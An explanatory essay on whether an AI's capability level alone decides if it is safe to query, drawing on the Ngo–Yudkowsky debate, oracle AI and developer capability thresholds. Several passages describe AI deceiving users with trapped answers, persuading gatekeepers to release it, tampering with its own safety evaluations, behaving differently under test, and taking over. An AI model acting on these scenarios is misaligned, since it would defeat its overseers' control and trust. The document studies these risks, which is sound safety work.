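# Does an AI System's Capability Level Alone Determine Whether It Is Safe to Query?

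## The question, and what it means to query an AI system

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a very capable AI system would be safe if people only asked it questions. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed this on 5 September 2021 in an online conversation hosted by the institute. Ngo imagined a human-level intelligence that, unlike people, had not evolved to do things much like taking over the world. He expected that people could question such a mind fairly safely, even if it were noticeably above human level. He asked how far above that level a system could go before it decided to take over, if its training had only taught it to do things like "answer questions and understand the world". Yudkowsky doubted that the useful abilities could be separated from the dangerous ones as easily as Ngo's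 question implied.

Ngo's question takes for granted that training makes a difference. The rival view is that capability settles the matter, and people can hold that view in three strengths:

- Weak systems are safe, whatever their training.
- Strong systems are dangerous, whatever their training.
- Two systems of equal capability are equally safe.

One can accept what the list says about weak and strong systems and still deny that equal capability means equal safety. Suppose that no system below some capability level L can cause a catastrophe, and that every system above some higher level H is too dangerous to use. Between L and H, capability alone does not determine whether a system is safe, because two equally capable systems may differ in their training, tendencies or access to the outside world. If L and H are close together, capability still settles nearly every case, but if they are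 far apart, most of the systems that anyone would want to query may fall between them.

### Terms

To *query* a system is to ask it for an answer, a plan, a proof or a design. The query includes any work the system does to produce the result, because a modern system may run code, search the web or call other programs before it replies.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats *capability* as a hidden quantity of which more is always better. In its model, the chance of success at a task is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as difficulty grows. A *capability level* summarises performance on all tasks in one such number. A *capability profile* gives a separate number for each field, so two systems with the same level can have quite different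 profiles. A *narrow system*, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has skill in one field and little ability outside it. A *general model* learns from broad data and can work in many fields, though not equally well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image.

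*Disposition*, which much of the literature calls propensity, is what a system tends to do when it is able to do several things. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with a bias towards red that has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias makes the system choose wrongly, however good its arithmetic. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger bias will produce the mistake. Success rises with ability, but it can fall when a tendency is either too strong or too weak. The researchers pushed six families of language models towards and away from traits such as risk aversion. Models with similar capability profiles then performed differently, and ability and disposition together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The tests measured success at tasks, many of them deliberately easy, rather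 than harm, but the results establish that a capability profile leaves part of a system's behaviour unexplained.

*Agency* is the tendency and ability to pursue goals in the world over long periods. It combines capability with disposition. Ngo conceded in 2021 that the term "agentic" was quite underspecified.

*Permissions* are the tools, data, accounts and actions available to a deployed system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates affordances, which are the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings, from permissions, which are the authorisations to use them. The broader definition above covers both. The playbook classes capabilities and propensities as intrinsic to a system, and affordances, permissions and place of deployment as extrinsic.

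The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, uses much the same divisions, listing capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an accepted one only if the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for harm to come about, and know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

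A system is *passively safe* if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. The *inability argument* is that such a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. Developers apply this reasoning when they set a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards. Not every threshold measures ability alone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds of leading developers. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, so a model can cross the first without crossing the second.

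Anyone who relies on a model's inability to cause harm has to measure that inability. Testers do this through *elicitation*, which means prompting, training or equipping a model so that a test brings out the most it can do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be under test, makes measurement harder, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common.

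The 2021 conversation also uses the term *pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's name for a feat large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He meant the example to show how much power such an act requires, and said he did not plan to carry it out. The term sets a demanding standard of usefulness, which a system can fail to meet even if it is perfectly safe to query.

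### How a query can lead to harm

A user may misuse a true answer. If someone asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily, a system that answers well could help them cause harm even if nothing is wrong with its own aims. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

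The answer may also be a trap for a user who means well. A design can contain a hidden flaw, a program can contain a back door, and an argument can be written to persuade its reader to do something foolish. Mistakes can injure people too, but more capable systems tend to make fewer mistakes, while their traps are harder to spot.

Harm may also occur before the system gives an answer. A system searching for a proof could break into other people's computers for extra processing power and then deliver a correct proof. Checking the proof would not reveal the break-in. Checking answers helps guard against traps in them, but it cannot undo harm done while the system was working or stop a malicious user from using a correct answer to cause harm.

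### Expected harm per query

A simple product helps to keep these cases apart:

expected harm per query = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that it succeeds × damage if it does

The sum covers every route from the query to harm. Terrorism analysts have long used a similar breakdown. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), from the American research organisation RAND, describes risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequences. For the misuse of AI, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, so a dangerous fact already in textbooks adds little to the total.

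Capability most clearly affects an attack's chance of success. An attack usually has several stages that must all succeed, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the stages' chances of success. Five stages with even odds give an overall chance of about 3%. If a better model raises each stage to 80%, the overall chance becomes 33%. A moderate gain in ability can therefore increase the danger tenfold. The system's capability profile matters as well as its level, because a near-zero chance at one stage keeps the overall chance near zero. An inability argument often depends on such a stage, and it fails if the user or another program can supply what the system lacks.

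Disposition and training mainly affect how likely a system is to attempt something harmful, such as complying with a malicious request, setting a trap or taking a harmful shortcut. Capability also has some effect on that likelihood, since a system that cannot conceive of a deception will not attempt one. RAND counts people as a threat only when they have both the intent and the capability to do damage.

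Permissions bear on all three factors. They determine what an attempt can affect, and so how much damage follows, as well as how long a system works unsupervised. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) replaces the single chance of a harmful action with a small chance at every step. If that chance is one in a thousand and the steps are independent, a task of ten steps has a 1% chance of at least one harmful action, and a task of a thousand steps has a 63% chance. Two systems with the same abilities and disposition can differ this much in their chance of a harmful action because one replies at once and the other works for hours.

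The factors are not independent, which limits what anyone can calculate with them. The US National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted that risk can soundly be broken down into threat, vulnerability and consequences, but found that multiplying them was an inadequate way to estimate the risk of terrorism, because each affects the others. The same is true of AI, since a capable attacker can suppress logs and outrun repairs, making damage harder to reverse in the cases where it is largest. Treating risk as a product of these factors helps locate a disagreement but gives a poor numerical estimate.

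### Four systems compared

| System | Harmful attempt | Success | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Almost no opening for one | Near zero outside the game | A lost game |
| Protein predictor | Comes from the user | Depends on the user's laboratory skill | Possibly large, if the user completes the other stages |
| Chat model without tools | Comes from the user or from a deceptive answer | Needs a person to act on the answer | Whatever the people it helps or persuades can do |
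| Agent with internet access | Can also arise at any step of the work | Needs no person between plan and action | Whatever its accounts and tools can reach |

The chess engine plays better than any human and is safe to query. So the claim that strong systems are dangerous can be true only if "strong" means highly capable across many fields rather than in just one.

A biological AI tool, such as a protein predictor, can be dangerous even if it has no goals of its own. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report by Bengio and colleagues, Fattahi (2026) relays the figure that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential. The danger from these tools depends on who queries them and what else that person can do.

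The comparison between the chat model and the agent is the hardest to settle, because a single model can fill both rows. Its weights, the numbers set by training, are the same in each case, but the expected harm differs. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that equal capability means equal safety. A defender of the claim can reply that a model with tools is more capable because it can do more, and OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" cyber threshold already refers to a "tool-augmented model". The reply is consistent, but it counts permissions as part of capability, so no test of the model by itself can determine whether the system is safe to query.

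### Oracle AI

The idea of a powerful system that only answers questions predates chat models. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines an oracle AI as a superintelligent system designed only to answer questions, with no ability to act in the world, and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the design in 2012 and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

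A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives reasons on both sides. A box with no robotic arms and no network connection removes many ways of escape. An oracle is also easier to specify, because political and religious groups that would never agree on the values of an AI that acts by itself could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. However, an oracle could still persuade the people who read its answers. The paper cites games in which Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He succeeded in three of the five games, though each gatekeeper stood to earn $10 for refusing. Five games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they do show that a physical barrier can fail if the person who controls it is persuaded to open it. An oracle could also supply brilliant technology with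 an undetectable flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off.

Most of the paper's "capability control" methods restrict what the oracle is allowed to do without reducing its intelligence. One proposal limits its output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that manipulation would take much longer. Another checks a random sample of answers after the oracle has given them. The sample has to be random because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might answer those differently, a problem researchers now call evaluation awareness.

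*Dreams of Friendliness* had raised a more basic objection, that a powerful optimiser without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". The companion paper partly agrees, suggesting that better boxes would bring little further gain and that the oracle's motivation has the most room for improvement. In 2021, Ngo started from motivation, considering a system whose training might never give it a reason to take over and asking how capable it could become before that changed.

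## The case that capability decides

The case that capability decides whether a system is safe to query rests on two claims. The first is that weak systems are safe because they cannot do harm, and the second is that any system capable enough to be worth querying is already dangerous. Someone who accepts both has little reason to ask about a system's training, disposition or permissions. Those might still matter for systems of intermediate capability, between the levels L and H, but such systems would not be very useful.

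The two halves have different supporters. AI developers rely on the first whenever they release a model on the grounds that it lacks a dangerous ability. Yudkowsky and several writers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have argued for the second.

### The inability argument

Spelled out, the inability argument has four steps:

1. Every route to a catastrophe requires certain abilities, and the developer has found the routes that matter.
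2. On each route, tests show that the system lacks at least one ability it would need.
3. Nobody who gets hold of the system can make up for what it lacks, whether with tools, further training, another program or their own skill.
4. So the system cannot contribute much to a catastrophe, whatever its training and whatever it tends to do.

The last step makes the argument appealing because it covers malicious users, traps hidden in answers and harm done while producing an answer, without needing a theory of what the system is trying to do. Evidence about a model's aims is hard to get. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, contrast AI with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build to a precise specification and understand how the parts behave. Developers of large neural networks find out what a model can do only after training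 it, and cannot explain its behaviour part by part. They can, however, give it a task and see whether it fails.

Lee and colleagues study safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. One claim they give as an example is that a model cannot perform some harmful task. They also discuss a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack skills.

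Even people who want frontier AI development to stop accept the argument for weak enough systems. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as "genuinely not smart enough to kill you".

The argument covers only catastrophe, so a system that passes may still do lesser harm. Each of the first three steps can also fail. A developer who cannot show that a model lacks an ability loses this reason for thinking it safe, but that failure does not show that the model is dangerous.

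### Capability thresholds in three frameworks

AI companies put the inability argument into policy by setting capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies and puts capability thresholds first among the elements those policies share.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) matches the four steps most closely. To set a "critical capability level", the company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities that a model would need to follow them. It then runs "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to that level. Testers try to give the model the supporting software and computing power that outsiders would probably give it, because outsiders may work harder than the company to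 draw out its abilities. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google DeepMind deems it acceptable to develop and deploy, because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. The company also sets alert thresholds, which should warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

The April 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances. A model below this level passes because it lacks the ability, but one that reaches it can still pass if Google DeepMind judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would lead to harm.

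The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar change of argument explicit. The version in force since July 2026 sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known kinds of weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds. A third concerns systems that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

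The remaining threshold concerns misaligned systems, meaning systems whose aims conflict with those of the people responsible for them. A system crosses it when it has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and people also rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic therefore calls it a "capability or usage threshold". Once a system crosses it, the developer should argue that the system will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. At first that argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations", but Anthropic does not expect these to be sufficient for long. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add restrictions on the system's access, monitoring of its behaviour, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic also warns that, at the threshold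 for automated research, AI systems may produce much of the analysis used to judge their own safety, and may be able to tamper with it.

OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it called "the foundation" of its approach when it published a companion document for regulators in May (OpenAI, 2026). *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes. Models with High capability need safeguards before deployment, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

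In August 2026 OpenAI could not make the inability argument for a new model called Astra. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Before it had proof, OpenAI required its strictest security for Astra workloads and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitoring took up roughly a fifth of the computing power spent on running the models it covered. By 1 September the company had enough evidence to say in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

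Two days later OpenAI released it, and described the stronger protections in *Safety overview* (2026). In August the company had named three safeguards for its more capable models. Monitoring detects concerning behaviour, alignment shapes the model's disposition so that harmful actions are less likely, and security uses permissions to limit what a system can reach. OpenAI relied on the first half of the capability case for as long as it could, and when that failed it did not conclude that nobody could safely use the model. Under all three frameworks, crossing a threshold does not by itself make a system too dangerous to deploy, so the second half of the case has to rest on other arguments.

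### Yudkowsky's replies to Ngo

Yudkowsky later asked people who summarise the 2021 conversation not to pick out his main idea. He explained that his arguments depend on which points the other person doubts, so a summary should report his replies and their context.

Ngo had said that some kinds of work seemed less dangerous because they involved "solving intellectual problems" rather than "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has outcomes in the world. If a powerful mind with the wrong aims controls any output that can set off a dangerous chain of events, it doesn't matter that its programmers call the work intellectual. He added that some problems are dangerous to solve because they require a powerful mind to think about fields in which harmful strategies then become easy to find. Similarly, a chemist designing an anaesthetic learns how molecules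 block nerve signals, and so also learns a good deal about nerve poisons.

This reply removes any sharp line between answering and acting, because a blueprint changes the world as soon as somebody builds from it. But the reply does not show that a powerful system's answers will be harmful. The mind in Yudkowsky's example is already "unaligned", so the argument depends on the system's disposition as well as its capability.

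Ngo then suggested that an AI might understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that he thinks of the relevant problems as searches for an input x whose result R(x) earns a high score S(R(x)). For an engineer, x might be a design, R(x) the behaviour of the finished machine, and S a measure of how well the machine does its job. If a system is good at this sort of search in general, changing the score gives it a different task without making it less able. An AI that finds good designs would then have much of the ability it needs to find good plans for taking power.

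Yudkowsky compared a system that drives red cars with one that drives blue cars to show how closely two skills can be related. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights little by little to improve its score. A network that learned to drive red cars this way would have learned about steering, braking and traffic, and almost all of that applies to blue cars. It would be able to drive a blue car even if nobody had trained it on one and it never drove one. Yudkowsky claimed that many useful and dangerous skills are related in the same way, and that people miss this because they do not know what the skills have in common. He told Ngo that if people knew how humans reuse their reasoning about stone tools and about one another to prove theorems, they would find it more plausible that skill at proofs could carry over to making tools and manipulating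 people.

As evidence, Yudkowsky noted that humans can design cars, although their brains have a region for vision and none for car design. Years earlier he had debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI systems to need separate training in many fields. GPT-3 had turned out to be more general than even Yudkowsky's side had predicted. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 counted against Hanson, but thought it also counted against Yudkowsky, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was unlike a human mind because it was an interaction between many shallow patterns it had memorised.

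Yudkowsky also thought that people who do not know how a skill works will imagine it to be more separate from other skills than it is. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump distinct abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears and assumed that any mind able to see must also hear. Because people can err in either direction, reflection alone will not show how close the useful and dangerous skills are, and finding out requires experiments on whether training a model in one field changes its behaviour in others.

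Ngo suggested that an AI trained on scientific work lasting a few hours or days might forget what it was doing if it ran for a month, because nothing in its training had required a long memory. Yudkowsky mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model which, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold increase surprising. Yudkowsky said that after seeing one, he would not be surprised by a hundredfold increase either. The example concerns only one ability, but it shows that a model can exceed the limits of what it saw in training.

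Yudkowsky himself pointed out that the red-car argument does not rule out trying to build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. He argued that narrow training will not remove the ability. Whether developers can train a system to refuse reliably is a separate question, about disposition.

### Turning up the dial

Yudkowsky argued that even if a system is weak enough to be safe today, someone may be able to make it stronger without inventing anything. He told Ngo that "cranking up" an AI meant running it on more GPUs and with larger bounds on its loops. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, looks ahead through possible moves, and its operators can let it search deeper. Nobody could do that with GPT-3. This was part of why he expected the first really dangerous system to look different from GPT-3 and to be one that people could strengthen in this way.

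He estimated that less than five years would pass between the arrival of roughly human-level AI and the point at which scaling it up would destroy the world. He gave the figure "to put numbers on things" and acknowledged that reality might surprise him.

Language models have since gained an adjustable setting of this kind. Google DeepMind includes "inference compute", the computing power a model uses while working on an answer, among the aids its testers should apply when measuring a model's abilities. The same weights can therefore produce a weaker or stronger system depending on how long someone lets them run, and an inability argument made at one setting may not hold at a higher one.

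The ability to adjust a model's capability supports the view that weakness is fragile protection. It gives less support to the view that only capability matters, because someone has to make the adjustment. Whether a model that is safe at its present setting stays safe depends on who can change the setting and what stops them.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky asked what anyone would do with a system that its developer had deliberately kept weak. He said he could build a very safe rock if a rock were enough to save the world.

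Early in the conversation, he argued that in the best case only a few groups would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as versatile as a human mind, for between three months and two years. After that, too many groups would have code that would destroy the world if someone turned it up. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its own system for a pivotal act. People could already perform any such act that didn't require a superintelligence, and he knew of none. The system would therefore have to be powerful enough to do something people cannot, and he thought no system that powerful would be safe merely because it was weak.

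Ngo proposed a gentler pivotal act, in which AI makes progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be even more dangerous than having an AI design microscopic machines, because solving alignment would require a system to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail. He hoped that if humanity survived, it would be by using a superintelligence only for engineering, which he called "lethally dangerous, but still less dangerous."

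Anthropic shares Yudkowsky's worry about other developers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that the first version of the company's policy included a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. It explained that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections.

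The pivotal-act argument depends on an unusually high standard of usefulness. A system that found a cure for a common cancer would be well worth querying, even though it would do nothing to stop a rival company. Ngo made a similar point when he predicted that people would first use such systems to create great wealth and make useful scientific advances. The argument supports the narrower claim that any system capable of a pivotal act is dangerous.

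The case that every useful system is dangerous also depends on the belief that people cannot stop dangerous AI projects by ordinary means. MIRI now calls for a moratorium on frontier AI development. If governments agreed on one and enforced it, nobody would need an AI to perform a pivotal act, and limited systems would only have to be worth their cost and risk. The case is therefore strongest if international agreement fails.

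### Novel science

A cure for cancer falls short of a pivotal act, but it may still require a dangerous kind of thinking. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) give much of the explanation that Yudkowsky found hard to give. Both worked at MIRI, though they wrote that the views were their own. They consider AI that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or at least speed it up dramatically. Their benchmark is a thirtyfold speed-up, which would mean the AI was doing about 97% of the work.

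The argument starts with a task such as curing cancer. Nobody can write out the steps, because nobody knows them. People can only describe the result, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. The researcher will meet varied obstacles that nobody predicted. An experiment may fail for an unknown reason, a supplier may send bad material, or the work may need a branch of mathematics that does not exist yet.

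A system could in principle store a response to every possible obstacle, but there are far too many. It is more efficient to keep track of the goal and work out a response to each obstacle as it arises. If an AI has overcome a hundred obstacles of some type in pursuit of a goal, we should expect it to overcome the next one. Barnett and Gillen call such an AI approximately *consequentialist*, meaning its behaviour is well described as choosing actions to bring about an outcome.

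They also give a formal version. Let a stand for the system's early actions, s for the later state of the world, and g for whether the system achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another, and ε is a small number. Once you know how the world turned out, in other words, learning what the system did tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A patient either has cancer cells left or does not, however the treatment came about. A rule such as "always follow this procedure" works the other way round. To check whether the system kept the rule, you look at its actions, and the eventual state of the world adds almost nothing.

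Barnett and Gillen accept that a system can pursue an outcome within rules, but they argue that simple rules are weak protection against a system that keeps searching for ways to reach its goal. If the rule forbids false statements, the system can still mislead people by choosing which true statements to make. A sturdier rule, such as a ban on manipulating someone, is most naturally defined by outcomes, such as whether the person's beliefs became less true. A long scientific project also requires the AI to learn new facts and skills, so its abilities during the project will differ from those it had when people tested it.

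The argument gives good reason to expect outcome-directed thinking from any AI that carries out a large project alone, but it does not show that the system will pursue a harmful outcome. For that, Barnett and Gillen need a further premise about training, namely that current methods, which reward a system for how it behaves, specify its goals very imprecisely. They say it is possible to create an aligned or safely constrained powerful AI, but unlikely with these methods. They also accept that AI can be both safe and economically useful for easier work, such as writing fairly simple code. Their argument is weaker where people divide a project up, because a researcher who asks a system for one step at a time keeps control of the goal. Human direction of the AI's learning is also a possible protection, though they think it would be much less efficient.

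### Persuasion

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, discusses a proposal they heard from senior figures in the field. Developers would build an AI with great rhetorical skill and use it to convince politicians around the world to ban dangerous AI development. The system would have no robots or biology laboratory. It would only talk, which looks like the most harmless thing an AI could do.

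The reply in the supplement starts from how hard the task would be. If one world leader walked into a room with the AI and came out with completely different views, other leaders would refuse to go in. To succeed anyway, the AI would have to predict how people might react to each thing it could say, and use those predictions to bring about an outcome they were determined to avoid. That would take a detailed understanding of people and of the world they talk about. A system with that understanding could probably also see that escaping its operators' control would help it better achieve its own goals, whatever they were.

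The proposal also faces a dilemma. If good arguments are enough to persuade politicians, people can present those arguments today. If persuading them takes much more than good arguments, the AI needs a level of persuasive ability that is dangerous in itself.

Persuasion is an especially good example for the capability case because the useful skill and the dangerous skill are the same. An AI that can write a speech no listener can resist could also persuade people to release it. Developers handle this danger differently. Google DeepMind has a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them.

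The example does not carry over easily to other work. Someone who asks for the structure of a protein does not want to be persuaded of anything. The supplement tries to extend the point by comparing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with ChatGPT. Deep Blue was narrow and changed little in the economy, while ChatGPT is general and led people to expect a great economic shift. These two examples suggest a link between generality and usefulness, but they do not rule out a narrow system that is very useful in its own field. The supplement is cautious here, saying that its authors have found no plan that is both narrow and able to save the world, and that they suspect this is no accident.

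The same page considers AI that only outputs mathematical proofs for another program to check. It raises little objection to the idea's safety, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop the next developer from building something dangerous.

### Why the level is not enough

Yudkowsky said something similar about mathematics in 2021. Ngo asked how far above human level a question-answering AI could go, and Yudkowsky replied that this was one of the rare cases where the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein mattered. He usually regarded that gap as very narrow. An AGI at the lower level that had trained only on fields like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, he said, provided that Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more concerned about an AGI at the Einstein level.

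He also described how a safe AI mathematician might work. It could memorise a huge number of shallow patterns in proofs by playing against itself, and rely on a wide memory and a deep search instead of humans' abstract understanding. An outer program would direct the search, as in DeepMind's AlphaZero. Such a system might prove theorems better than any human without being agentic. He was not sure that it would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out. He was distinguishing systems by their training data and design, not by how well they performed.

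Yudkowsky worried more about using AI for science than for mathematics because people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a program can check a formal proof. An AI scientist must also model the real world to form hypotheses about it, and often has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions that will have particular effects. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would not need to plan experiments. Yudkowsky accepted that this was "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", but he doubted that it would be enough for any pivotal act.

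When Ngo tried to summarise Yudkowsky's position, Yudkowsky replied that much of his concern was about what would happen first, with systems that resemble today's, and not about what was possible in principle. He expected the likely successors of current methods to generalise to taking over the world if they became superhuman enough at almost any task X. He said that how fast this happened "does depend on X". It would plausibly happen later for theorem proving, at a higher level of skill, and sooner for profitable tasks. Two systems at the same level could therefore differ in how dangerous they were, depending on the field they had become skilled in.

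MIRI develops this idea most fully in its note on medicine. The note carries no publication date, but it refers to "state-of-the-art 2024 systems", so MIRI must have written it in 2024 or later. It asks how an international project might get medical benefits from AI if all other frontier development were illegal. MIRI's first answer is that nobody should try. It then describes what the least reckless attempt might look like:

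1. A weak AI reads medical papers and translates the ideas and facts in them into a special-purpose language.
2. The project trains a new AI on those facts alone. The new system never reads about human psychology, computer programming or the wider world.
3. The researchers gradually make the new system more capable and watch for the first sign of trouble.
4. When a sign appears, they stop. They do not patch the system until the sign disappears and then carry on.

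The translation matters because ordinary papers contain much more than medicine. They mention institutions, computers and other people, and their style reveals a lot about how their authors think. A system trained on the papers themselves would learn this too, so MIRI would not train even a biology-only AI directly on biology papers.

The note calls everything the AI needs to know, and every new level of skill, a "safety burden", and it treats some burdens as greater than others. MIRI guesses that an AI becomes dangerous sooner if it learns programming, AI research, human psychology, the prediction of individual people, or game theory (the mathematics of conflict and cooperation) than if it learns medicine.

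MIRI gives no formula, but the idea can be written as a weighted sum, in which the system's skill in each field is multiplied by the burden of that field. As an invented example, let a unit of medical skill have a burden of 1 and a unit of programming skill a burden of 5. A system with 8 units of medicine and 2 of programming then carries a burden of 18, while one with 2 units of medicine and 8 of programming carries a burden of 42, though both have 10 units of skill in total. If capability level alone determined whether a system is safe to query, the weights would have to be equal.

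MIRI insists that skills do not stay separate for ever. Some problems in medicine reward general intelligence, so an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually get better at everything else. MIRI calls medical facts "shadows cast by a larger world", and a powerful enough system would use them to work out what that world is like. An AI's capability profile therefore matters for a while, but its general level becomes the deciding factor if developers keep improving it. MIRI does not know at what point that happens, but thinks a medical AI project could possibly produce cures for cancer and many disorders of ageing before the first warning sign.

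How the project ends also depends on who runs it. MIRI would trust only a handful of people to stop when they should, and it does not think governments should take its word for who those people are.

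## The case that training and scope matter

If MIRI is right that some skills make an AI dangerous sooner than others, developers can make a system safer by choosing what it learns. Ngo made a broader case for the importance of training. He suspected that people want power because of how they became intelligent, and that an AI trained differently could become just as intelligent without wanting power. Other researchers have since proposed designs that leave out something a dangerous system would need, such as goals of its own, wide-ranging skills or knowledge of people.

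### What evolution did to people

Much of the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky concerned the origins of human ambition. Ngo thought people want to take over the world mainly because doing so closely resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over their tribe. Their ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and lived in groups that rewarded seeking power. Ngo also mentioned the "genomic bottleneck", meaning that genes do not pass on what a parent has learned, so each child has to learn it again. He thought this had made people more agentic and better at unfamiliar tasks, which Yudkowsky found indisputable.

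By contrast, evolution did very little to prepare human brains for science. Ngo inferred that it should be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's gift for science than one with an equal gift for taking over the world. He expected AI systems to become far better than people at understanding the world before they became far better at seeking power.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but repeated his warning that people underestimate how much such skills have in common. He also denied that people seek power only because of evolution, and Ngo accepted this. Yudkowsky said that removing five reasons something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who was following the discussion, suggested that differences between men and women might be relevant evidence. Yudkowsky replied that men may seek power for reasons that are not smart, but that men and women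 who are smart enough follow the same reasoning.

Human history gives each side some support. People's talent for mathematics supports Yudkowsky's point that abilities extend beyond the tasks that produced them. But being able to seize power is different from wanting to, and Ngo's account of how humans came to want power is plausible. An AI might still come to want power by reasoning that it helps with almost any goal. It would first need goals beyond answering the current question, and Ngo doubted that training only on questions would produce them.

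### Traits that training may leave out

Ngo thought an AI might solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness, in the sense of knowing that it was an AI or that people were training it. Almost every organism has some model of itself, but he doubted that an AI would develop one unless training strongly favored it. Yudkowsky argued that even if science does not strictly require a system to model itself, developers might build one that came very close to doing so. Training could then produce a self-model by accident, especially if it helped even slightly with the task.

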